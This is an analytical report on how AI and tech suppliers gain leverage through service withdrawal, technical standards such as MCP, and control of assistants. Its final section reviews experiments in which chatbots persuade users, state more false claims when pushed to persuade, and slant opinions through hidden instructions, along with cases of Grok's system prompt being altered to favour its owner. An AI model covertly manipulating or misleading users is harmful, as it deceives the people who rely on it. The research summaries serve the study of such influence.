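Ukraine kept using Starlink because it had nothing comparable. In April 2025, the European satellite company Eutelsat had fewer than a thousand terminals there, compared with roughly 50,000 for Starlink. The case also provides rare evidence of an official deferring to a supplier. Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's head of policy, told *The New Yorker* that he had thought it important to treat Musk like a statesman because of his influence over the issue.

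#### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court in The Hague depended on Microsoft for email and office software. In February 2025, US president Donald Trump sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, which meant that American companies risked penalties if they served him. The Associated Press reported in May, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

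Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court. It acknowledged that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, but it is unclear from public reports who made the decision or who closed the account. In October 2025, the court said it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German package, apparently because of the loss of that one account.

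#### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a program that helps people write software using models from several AI companies, including OpenAI. In June 2026, SpaceX announced it would buy Anysphere, the startup that makes Cursor, for $60 billion, and it completed the purchase in August, according to the reporters Shah and Kalia. SpaceX had merged with Musk's AI company xAI in February, so the purchase gave one of OpenAI's rivals ownership of an OpenAI customer. Fortune (2026) describes the purchase as a way to compete with the coding tools of Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

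On August 28, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI intended to end its contract with Cursor, proposed November 12 as the shutoff date, and said Cursor would get no future models. OpenAI attributed the decision to distrust of Musk's companies, saying that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The Cursor contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and OpenAI said the 76 days' notice was the longest the contract provided.

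Cursor doesn't seem to have depended heavily on OpenAI. Its co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models handled only 5 percent of its AI traffic, according to Hart (2026), in *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition*. Truell had an interest in playing down the loss, and that small share could still have included work that mattered a great deal to some customers. But developers could have kept using supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts, according to *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC. IDC reads the withdrawal as a competitive move that would strengthen OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex, which differs from OpenAI's explanation.

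In the end OpenAI didn't cut Cursor off. On November 12 it extended access without setting a new deadline, according to the French technology site Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says the deal keeps OpenAI's models in Cursor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, and includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs.

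Neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic reports speculation that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX didn't want to lose popular models from a product it had just paid $60 billion for. If so, both sides had something to lose, and OpenAI could not dictate terms to a customer with good alternatives. But OpenAI did get its stronger protections, and announcing the cut-off may have helped.

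#### Restricted models

A supplier can also withhold a model from people who have never had it. Anthropic did so with its Mythos models. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it offered the model to a limited set of organizations before opening it to other paying customers. The December agreement with SpaceX widened access again.

A bank that isn't on such a list keeps the services it already had, but it may fall behind because banks on the list can use the model to find flaws in their own software first. Developers have a good safety reason to keep a model that is good at hacking away from most people. But a developer could also use the list to reward friendly customers and governments, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has done this.

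### When withdrawing a service becomes coercive

Under the working test, a supplier may stop serving a customer as long as it uses no force and breaks no law or contract. OpenAI's plan for Cursor passes if the contract allowed cancellation, as OpenAI says it did. Refusing to extend Starlink to Crimea also passes. If SpaceX switched off existing coverage around Kherson, whether that passes depends on what it had promised and to whom.

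The court's case is different because a government was involved as well as a supplier. The United States used no force against the court, but it threatened American companies with penalties if they served the prosecutor, and Microsoft was obeying the law. As with export controls, the government coerced people at home to put pressure on people abroad.

The case for calling a supplier's withdrawal coercion is strongest when the supplier attaches a demand. A supplier that will quit unless an insurer drops a lawsuit is using the insurer's dependence to get its way, whereas one that quits because a contract loses money wants nothing from the customer. Whether the demand is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline. It counts as non-coercive under the working test wherever competition law and extortion law allow it, though many people would reasonably say the test is too lenient here.

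The test looks most lenient in wartime. In February 2025, Reuters reported that American negotiators pressing Ukraine for a minerals deal had raised the possibility of cutting off its access to Starlink. Musk called the report false. Such a threat would involve no American force, but losing communications would leave soldiers more exposed to Russian force. Hayek's exception for services crucial to someone's existence would probably cover such a threat.

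The length of notice also affects dependence. An insurer that needs a year to replace its system gets little help from 76 days' notice, but with two years it could leave without a crisis. A law requiring long notice for essential services would reduce dependence without forcing anyone to supply a customer forever.

### How customers and countries can become less dependent

Emerson lists four ways the weaker side can restore balance. It can want the service less, find it elsewhere, make the stronger side value the relationship more, or join with others so that the stronger side has nobody else to turn to. An insurer might keep some staff who can process claims by hand, pay for a backup system, offer the supplier valuable data, or negotiate jointly with other insurers.

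Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that the insurer loses its system and needs 12 months to replace it. The expected loss is 2 percent of $360 million, or $7.2 million a year. A backup that could take over within a month would reduce this to $0.6 million, so it is worth up to $6.6 million a year. A public authority might want to pay more, because the backup would also make the insurer less afraid to speak openly and would keep a rival supplier in business for other customers.

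Second suppliers have worked best where products are already similar. Cursor could lose OpenAI's models and still offer others, and Khan could get another email account. Ukraine had a second satellite supplier, but it was far too small to replace Starlink.

Suppliers can't take back open-weight models that customers already have. The best of these models trail the leading closed ones by some months, which might not matter for processing insurance claims. But an insurer would need computing power to run one, and switching could still take months unless the insurer had connected and tested the model in advance.

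**Sovereign AI programs** are government efforts to build AI models and computing power under domestic control. In September 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters, trained on a Swiss supercomputer with Nvidia chips. Apertus was well behind the leading models. In October 2025, South Korea announced that its government and companies would obtain more than 260,000 Nvidia chips. In February 2025, the European Union announced a plan to raise €20 billion for up to five very large AI computing centers.

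These programs have added domestic models and computing power, but American and Chinese models still dominate the leading ranks, and the programs rely heavily on one American chip company. Still, depending on a foreign company for chips is safer than depending on one for a service, because a supplier can shut off a service overnight, while chips a country has already bought normally keep running.

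**Stockpiled compute** can help a buyer after supply is restricted. The Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their export in 2022, which gave DeepSeek's researchers a head start that later buyers couldn't easily get. But a stockpile loses value as new chips improve. If performance per dollar doubles every two years, a stockpile that matches a rival's yearly purchases today will match only a quarter of what the rival can buy for the same money four years later. That could still be enough for an insurer that only has to process claims, but not for a country trying to keep up with an AI leader.

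## Control through technical standards and defaults

A country that has its own chips and runs an open-weight model still needs its AI systems to work with other people's software. That requires shared technical standards, such as a common format for requests. Whoever writes a standard might gain influence even over people who never buy anything from them.

### How a standard gives its sponsor influence

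The sponsor of a standard is the company or government that creates and promotes it. Suppose the sponsor is an AI company that publishes a free standard for how AI agents identify themselves to online shops. Shops support it so that the company's users can buy from them. Other AI companies then adopt it so that their agents can use the same shops, which persuades more shops to support it. Economists call this a network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.

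The sponsor's influence comes from deciding what the next version allows. It could require every agent to carry a certificate that only the sponsor issues, or prioritize the features its own model needs. By then, a shop that refuses the new version may lose many customers.

The sponsor can also leave the standard unchanged and make its own product the default, the one people get unless they choose another. Court documents show that Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in the Safari browser.

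### Arthur's model of competing technologies

A standard can win even if half its eventual users would have preferred another, as the economist Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He first set out his model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

People arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose standard A or standard B for good. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. For someone who prefers B,

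value of A = a + s·nA

value of B = b + s·nB

where a and b are what each standard is worth to this person with no other users, nA and nB are the numbers who have already adopted each, and s is the value that each adopter adds. This person chooses A when

nA − nB > (b − a) / s

Suppose the person prefers B by 10 units and each adopter adds 0.1. The threshold is 10 / 0.1, or 100. With a at 50 and b at 60, the choice looks like this:

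| A's adopters | B's adopters | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 70 | 80 | B |
| 300 | 200 | 80 | 80 | Tie |
| 301 | 200 | 80.1 | 80 | A |

Once A's lead passes 100, everyone chooses A and B never recovers. If the people who prefer A feel equally strongly, B wins in the same way when it gets more than 100 ahead. Before either side gets that far ahead, the lead goes up and down like the score in a game of coin tosses. One side wins after about 10,000 adopters on average. If each adopter added 1 unit instead of 0.1, the threshold would be 10 and one side would win after about 100 adopters on average.

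A head start of 50 adopters raises A's chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent. A sponsor might therefore give its standard away at first, or pay early users to adopt it. After one side has won, small subsidies for the other no longer change anyone's choice.

But Arthur assumes that both technologies are open to everyone and that nobody manipulates them. His model explains why people get stuck with a standard, but not why this would give a sponsor control over them. In his opening example, drivers on an island all end up on the same side of the road, and no one gains power over them as a result.

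Other economists have questioned how often people get stuck with a worse standard. An article on the legal website FindLaw argues that lock-in matters only if a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching wouldn't cost much. Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, and he cites a report that the rival Dvorak layout is 35 percent faster. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak was poor. This dispute matters less for control, because a sponsor could have power over people even if they use the best standard available.

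Arthur himself notes that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of extra adopters run out. An AI assistant that can use 5,000 tools may be almost as useful as one that can use 10,000, in which case two ways of connecting tools could both survive.

### De facto standards, standards bodies and law

People follow a de facto standard because nearly everyone else does. Formal standards come from organizations with membership rules and votes, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and are usually voluntary. Legal rules bind people whether or not they find them useful.

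A single standard can be widely adopted by companies, published by a formal standards body, and required by law. An industry group designed the USB-C connector, and many phone makers adopted it because chargers and cables were easy to find. The International Electrotechnical Commission then published it as an international standard. Since December 2024, EU law has required it on new phones that charge by cable. Apple had switched its iPhones from its own connector to USB-C the year before.

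### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is the leading de facto standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company database. Connecting 5 AI applications to 200 tools could take 1,000 separate integrations, one for each pair, but only 205 implementations if every application and tool supports a common protocol. @IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, an article in the Japanese trade press, uses this kind of calculation to explain why MCP spread so fast.

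Most of Anthropic's main rivals have adopted its Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) lists ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that use it, and counts more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through the protocol. According to AI Central's *Ungovernable By Definition*, the Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba both launched AI agent platforms that support MCP in September 2026, and Huawei's runs entirely on its own processors.

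In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, each paid $350,000 for top-level membership, according to the technology news site The Stack. This bought them influence over the foundation's strategy, budget and choice of new projects, but not control of MCP. The project keeps full autonomy over its technical direction, according to the announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

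Anyone can propose a change to the protocol, but a small group decides. The Model Context Protocol governance rules provide for:

- Maintainers, who look after particular parts of the project.
- Core Maintainers, who steer the specification and can overrule Maintainers by majority vote.
- Lead Maintainers, who can veto any decision and who appoint and remove Core Maintainers.

The Model Context Protocol has two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky. Both worked at Anthropic when Delimarsky took the role in April 2026, according to a maintainer update (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the protocol's contributor ladder, they hold the role for life, and if one leaves, the other picks the successor. Only Lead Maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules. Two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and a Linux Foundation company must then approve the changes.

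Amazon's cloud business, AWS, tells customers in *Shaping the future of MCP* that no single company will dictate the protocol's direction. The rules support this in one respect. They reserve no seats for companies, so Soria Parra would keep his veto if he moved to OpenAI. The Core Maintainers also include people from Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. But as long as both Lead Maintainers work for Anthropic, its employees can block any change the others want.

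The July 2026 version, for example, changed how applications and tools communicate, so many developers had to rewrite their software. It also began phasing out several features, including one that let a tool request text from the user's AI model. According to the release notes from Model Context Protocol (2026), these features will keep working for at least twelve months, so developers who relied on them have at least that long to find alternatives.

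Anthropic gains a say in the protocol's design, and its Claude models can use tools that developers build mainly for ChatGPT's larger audience. Anthropic earns no license fees, and data passing between another company's application and a tool doesn't go through it.

### European standards for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. For example, these systems must be accurate enough for their purpose, and people must be able to oversee them. The Act leaves how to meet these requirements to technical standards. In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organizations, to write those standards.

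Experts nominated by national standards bodies write the draft standards in a joint committee, and the national bodies vote on them. The Commission then decides whether to list a standard in the EU's Official Journal. If it does, regulators presume that a company following the standard meets the matching legal requirement. A company can ignore the standard, but must then prove compliance another way. The same organizations can revise a standard later, and the Commission can write its own specifications if they fail to produce one.

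Companies have a strong incentive to take part. If one draft requires a system to keep records in a form that a company's software already produces, while another would force the company to rebuild that software, a single expert on the committee might save it millions. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. Large American technology companies were among the employers.

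That shows access, which is weaker than control. The companies have different interests, and each expert has to persuade others. The companies may have a larger advantage over people who aren't there. Microsoft can easily pay several experts to attend meetings for years, but a startup or a patients' group usually can't.

The EU's standards might give it influence abroad, because a foreign company that has to meet them to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. But a company can also keep a product out of Europe. Meta did this in 2024 with a model that could process images, citing uncertainty about European rules.

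The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but the first draft written for the Act, on quality management, didn't reach public consultation until October 2025. At that point, nobody could use a finished standard to show compliance.

### American export packages and Chinese standards diplomacy

A government can also spread its country's technology without making other countries' laws. In July 2025, US president Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a program for exporting complete AI packages, which combine chips and data centers, data systems, models, security and applications. Groups of companies propose packages, and the department consults other parts of the government and chooses which proposals to support. The chosen groups can get help from American diplomats and public lenders.

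The companies keep control of their own products, and the US government can change the conditions for support or the rules for exporting chips. The order's stated aim is to maintain American dominance through worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models.

The United Arab Emirates accepted a similar arrangement two months before the order, agreeing to host a very large data center complex with American chips. According to the Commerce Department, it also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to stop the chips from reaching others. The United States gained some influence over another country's rules because it controlled the supply of chips, and a technical standard alone would not have been enough.

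China puts more emphasis on international organizations. Three days after Trump's order, it published an action plan for global AI governance that supports a larger role for ISO and the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU). It also proposed a new world organization for AI cooperation, possibly based in Shanghai. ITU standards are voluntary, but some developing countries copy them into national rules because writing their own would be expensive. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that Chinese companies were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition. If governments adopted these standards, the companies could sell them products that already complied.

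Others may reject a proposed standard. Around the same time, Huawei and its partners asked the ITU to work on New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic protocols. European and American governments and internet engineers objected, and the ITU didn't adopt it.

The export program also makes a country that adopts it far more dependent on American companies than MCP does. A ministry that buys a whole American package depends on American suppliers for chips, cloud services and models. Huawei uses MCP, which the American company Anthropic wrote, without depending on Anthropic for anything.

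### Whether a standard confers control

Arthur's numbers illustrate how far a sponsor could go in imposing changes users don't want. Suppose A has 500 adopters and B has 200, and that people can now switch. For someone who prefers B, A is worth 100 and B is worth 80. A's sponsor could make the next version up to 20 units worse before this person would switch to B without others doing the same.

But if all 700 people moved to B together, the same person would get 130. The sponsor's power therefore depends on users' inability to move together. Moving together would be very hard for millions of shops, but much easier in the case of MCP, because a few companies make the most popular AI applications. Engineers from several of them already meet every two weeks to run the protocol, and its open license lets them copy it and develop their own version. If Anthropic's employees used their veto to favor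 Claude, the others could leave with most of the users.

MCP may even weaken Anthropic's hold on its own customers. The hospital group's $1.2 million cost of switching suppliers includes reconnecting its patient records. If that work accounts for $480,000 and MCP makes it unnecessary, the switching cost falls by $20,000 a month over a 24-month contract. The most the supplier can charge above its rival's price falls from $70,000 to $50,000 a month.

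Reports of MCP's success mostly measure use. Monthly downloads of its software kits rose from 97 million in December 2025 to almost 500 million in July 2026, although the later figure covers kits for more programming languages. Automated systems often download the same software repeatedly, so the number of users is certainly much smaller. Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Launches MCPA Certification to Validate MCP Expertise* says that ChatGPT users' calls to tools through MCP in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. That growth took place in a rival's product, where OpenAI decides which tools to promote.

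A change that most adopters opposed but had to accept would be better evidence of influence. The July 2026 version forced developers to rewrite software, but it doesn't qualify because its main change was among the most requested, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all praised it in the announcement.

A sponsor can get more control by tying an open standard to something closed. Google lets anyone use the basic Android software for free, but phone makers that wanted its app store had to agree not to sell phones with incompatible versions of Android. In 2018, the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for this and related practices. An AI company could similarly support an open protocol but admit only approved tools to the directory its users see, so the directory would affect which tools they use more than the protocol would.

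AI might also make standards less important. Some developers argue that agents need MCP less if they can use a computer's command line, a claim the protocol's maintainers discussed at the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026). An agent that can read a tool's instructions and write its own connection doesn't need both sides to agree on a format beforehand. In Arthur's model, each extra adopter would then add less value, and a sponsor would need a much larger lead to lock people in.

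### Buterin's case for forced openness

Vitalik Buterin wants governments and users to push openness further. In *Balance of Power*, a December 2025 essay on his website, he argues that two things used to keep any one actor from becoming too powerful: large organizations were hard to coordinate, and their knowledge spread to others. He says automation now makes very large organizations easier to run, and less knowledge spreads because companies can let people use a product without letting them study or change it.

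His answer is to spread technology on purpose. One way is mandated diffusion, in which the state makes companies share technology or stop blocking its spread. He cites the EU's USB-C rule, China's requirements that foreign companies transfer technology, and an American ban on contracts that stop employees from joining competitors. A federal court struck down the American ban in 2024 before it took effect. He also suggests taxing products according to how proprietary they are, with no tax for a company that shares its technology with the world.

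The other way is adversarial interoperability, a term from the writer Cory Doctorow for tools that connect to a platform without its owner's permission. An alternative app for a social network might show the same posts without the owner's advertisements or ranking, so users could keep their contacts and escape much of the owner's control. In AI, such a tool might copy a user's stored conversations from one assistant to another, or let an independent agent shop on a website that allows only its own agent.

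#### Security

Platform owners often object that such tools put users at risk. In December 2023, the startup Beeper released an app that let Android phones use Apple's iMessage service. Apple blocked it within days and said the app exposed users to spam and attempts to steal their data. Beeper replied that the app made conversations safer, because messages between iPhones and Android phones had previously been unencrypted. Both claims could be true, and Apple also had a commercial reason to keep iMessage exclusive to its own devices.

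The risk is greater for AI agents, which may have access to a user's email and bank account. Even connections that everyone has agreed to can be unsafe. The July 2026 version of MCP fixed a flaw that could make an application confuse one login service with another. A regulator could require outside tools to pass a security test and forbid platforms from blocking those that pass. This would partly answer the objection, but tools would then need the regulator's permission instead of the platform owner's.

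Mandated diffusion has a more serious problem if it covers the models themselves, because nobody can take back a published model that is good at hacking. Buterin relies on cheap defense to limit the harm, so his proposal would be dangerous if attackers kept the advantage.

#### Incentives

Companies may also invest less if they have to share the results. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and would earn $3 billion after running costs. If the law makes the company publish the model immediately and competition cuts those earnings to $1.5 billion, the company would lose $500 million, so it won't build the model. If publication comes a year later and earnings fall only to $2.6 billion, the company still makes $600 million.

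A long delay protects the incentive but achieves less. The best open-weight models already trail the best closed ones by several months, so a model that its developer had to publish after two years would probably be obsolete. Buterin's tax is more flexible, since a company could pay to keep its most valuable secrets. But officials would have to judge how proprietary each product was, and companies might publish the unimportant parts to get a lower rate.

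Adversarial interoperability takes less away from companies because they keep control of the model, but for the same reason it does less to reduce their power. An outside app can improve how people use an AI model, but the model still runs on its owner's computers, and the owner can raise the price, change how the model behaves or close the app's accounts.

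## Influence through the assistants that people consult

The owner of a popular assistant decides how it answers, and so might influence what its users think about, believe and choose without ordering anyone to do anything. This would be close to Lukes's third dimension of power, in which people never form objections they might otherwise have raised.

ChatGPT alone reaches about one person in seven worldwide each week, going by OpenAI's user figures, though that includes people who use it only for everyday requests such as recipes. OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion by the autumn of 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still giving a figure of more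 than 1.2 billion in December.

### How an answer can steer its reader

Suppose a state is about to vote on a tax on the electricity that data centers use. An AI company that would have to pay the tax also supplies the assistant many voters consult. The company could slant the assistant's answers in at least five ways, and researchers could measure each one.

| Channel | Slanted answer | What to measure |
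|---|---|---|
| Order | Begins with the jobs the tax might cost | How often each argument comes first |
| Omission | Leaves out what data centers do to household electricity bills | How often answers include each fact on a fixed list |
| Sources | Cites mostly studies that the industry paid for | Share of citations by type of publisher |
| Default | Drafts a letter against the tax when the user hasn't taken a side | Which side the draft takes, and how many users change it |
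| Open argument | Says the tax is a mistake | Change in users' opinions compared with a control group |

Ordering and omitting information influences people mostly by changing what they think about. Communication researchers call this agenda-setting. In 1968, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most in the presidential campaign, and compared the answers with the news those voters could see. They reported in 1972 that the media and the voters ranked the issues almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97.

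A correlation can't show whether the news influenced voters or whether editors covered what voters already cared about. In 1982, Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder edited television newscasts to test whether the news influenced viewers. People who watched a week of newscasts with extra stories about weak national defenses came to consider defense more important.

Critics can't all see what an assistant tells its users, as they can a newspaper's front page, because each user gets a private answer. Newer products also choose what to bring up. OpenAI's agents, called dots, watch a user's email and calendar and point out things the user may have missed. A dot that regularly flagged news about lost jobs but not about electricity bills would be setting an agenda, even if every item was true.

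People often merge three claims about this influence, though the evidence for each differs. There is strong experimental evidence that assistants can persuade people when instructed to, and moderate evidence that they lean politically without instructions. The claim that a company has used its assistant for its own ends rests on only a handful of cases in which a company changed political answers.

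### Persuasion on instruction

The largest experiments are in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Almost 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. On average, the conversations lasted nine minutes and moved people 9.4 points further than a control group.

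Larger models persuaded somewhat better, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. A small open model became about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o when it wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that another model predicted would work best. Having the most capable model may therefore give an AI leader only a modest advantage in persuasion, and its larger advantage is that so many people already talk to its assistant.

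Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a percentage point to their persuasive effect on average. Supplying many facts, or claims that sounded like facts, worked better. But when the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to emphasize information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

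*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether talking with a model could sway voters during real election campaigns, with about 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. Each participant talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, the model for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the model for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward him, according to Polskie Radio. These effects are small, but about four times those of video advertisements in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, supporters of the opposing candidate moved by up to 10 points. David Rand, a senior author, said in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that roughly one in ten respondents in those two countries changed their answer when asked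 how they would vote that day.

In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary people by 8.2.

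The advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The models wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held a model to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. People also couldn't tell when they were being misled. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

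AI was also better at getting people to act. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

Most of the change in opinions fades.

| Experiment | Immediate effect | What remained later |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 9.4 points | 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect after one month |
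| Lin and colleagues, United States | 2.3 to 3.9 points | About a third after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

The figure for the effect that remained in the American election experiment comes from a referee's report on the manuscript, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. In the 2026 experiments, researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect after 5 to 10 months, or AI's effect on donations after about 4.5 months.

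An assistant's supplier could try again, though. Suppose that one conversation a month moves somebody 10 points and that 40 percent of any change survives until the next month. The total after each new conversation would approach

10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points

and fall to about 7 before the next one. Nobody has tested this over many months, and people may become harder to move as they hear the same case again.

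### Slant that users do not notice

The models in these experiments argued openly for a position. A supplier that wanted to hide its influence would probably prefer the other four channels, for which the studies are smaller.

Researchers at the University of Washington gave ChatGPT hidden instructions, such as to respond as a radical left Democrat. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats, according to GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*. The participants first asked about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than a standard marriage. According to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political*, the researchers chose these topics so that few participants would already have firm opinions. Members of both parties tended to shift toward the chatbot's bias.

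The participants then played a mayor dividing money among four city services. The conservative version of ChatGPT turned the conversation away from education and welfare and toward veterans and public safety. This is agenda-setting in McCombs and Shaw's sense, because the chatbot could change the budget without criticizing schools. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also found that changing only the framing of the same content changed how 336 people would set the American defense budget.

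A writing assistant's suggestions can act like defaults, since accepting one is easier than writing something else. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favored one side, and their writing and later survey answers moved toward that side. In later experiments with 2,582 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that most participants didn't notice the slant in the suggestions, and that warning them about it didn't reduce its effect.

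#### Earlier experiments with search engines

Concern about the order in which information appears began with search engines. In 2015, the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that putting pages favorable to one candidate at the top of the results could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20 percent or more. They measured this shift relative to the candidate's initial support, so if 50 out of 100 people favored a candidate before searching and 60 did afterwards, the shift was 20 percent rather than 10.

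The effect was largest when Americans judged Australian candidates they knew almost nothing about. Among Indian voters during a real election, it was only about 11 percent. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022) describes a similar experiment with 1,138 American voters and a simulated voice assistant. A single biased answer shifted preferences by more than 40 percent, but these voters were again judging Australian candidates.

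Attempts to replicate the ranking effect have had mixed results. In 2017, Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues found a shift of 39 percent, close to the 37 percent in a comparable original experiment. In 2021, Tim Draws and colleagues showed people balanced sets of results on five debated topics and changed only the order. The order did not affect how much people's attitudes changed. Their exploratory analysis suggested that people adopt whichever view is more common in the pages they read. If so, leaving pages out may matter more than ranking them lower, and an assistant that gives one short answer leaves out nearly everything.

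### Political lean without instructions

Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots, and most of the questionnaires placed most of the chatbots left of center. Five models that hadn't been trained to act as chatbots didn't show this lean, though their answers were often too incoherent to be informative. Rozado also moved a model to a chosen place on the political spectrum by training it on a modest amount of slanted text, so a supplier could easily slant a chatbot on purpose.

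Questionnaires are a poor guide to ordinary use, because few people ask an assistant whether it agrees with a list of statements. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They had 1,912 people read about historical events in either Wikipedia entries or AI-generated summaries. GPT-4o's default summaries left readers with more liberal opinions than Wikipedia did, though nobody had told the model to persuade. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) calls the effects modest but suggests that they could compound. The comparison can't show which text was slanted, since Wikipedia may have a slant of its own.

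Repeated use could strengthen such effects. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes experiments, none of them about politics, in which people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves.

An unintended bias gives a supplier little control unless it matches what the supplier wants. 80,000 Hours points out that assistants could end up favoring their makers because nobody thought carefully about how training might skew them. For example, if a company trained its assistant on conversations in which employees rewarded polite answers about the company, the assistant's answers could be slightly too favorable to the company on every subject.

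### Companies that changed their assistants' answers

The best-documented changes to a deployed assistant's political answers involve Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users discovered that its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, included one to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and the company removed the instruction. In May, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI again blamed an unauthorized change.

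Musk made other changes openly. In July 2025, Grok answered that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and by the next day the answer had changed to low birth rates. *The New York Times* put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that more than half of the answers moved to the right between May and July, while about a third, mostly on social issues, moved to the left.

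The owner of an assistant can therefore change its political answers for millions of people overnight. But there is no good evidence that the changes to Grok altered what its users believed, or that xAI gained anything from them. Musk may simply have wanted Grok to agree with him.

Governments also influence what assistants say. Since 2023, China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot declines to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. In July 2025, Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only language models that his administration considers ideologically neutral. That order doesn't directly cover what companies sell to the public, but it gives them a reason to please the government. A leading country could use such rules to influence foreign users through several competing companies.

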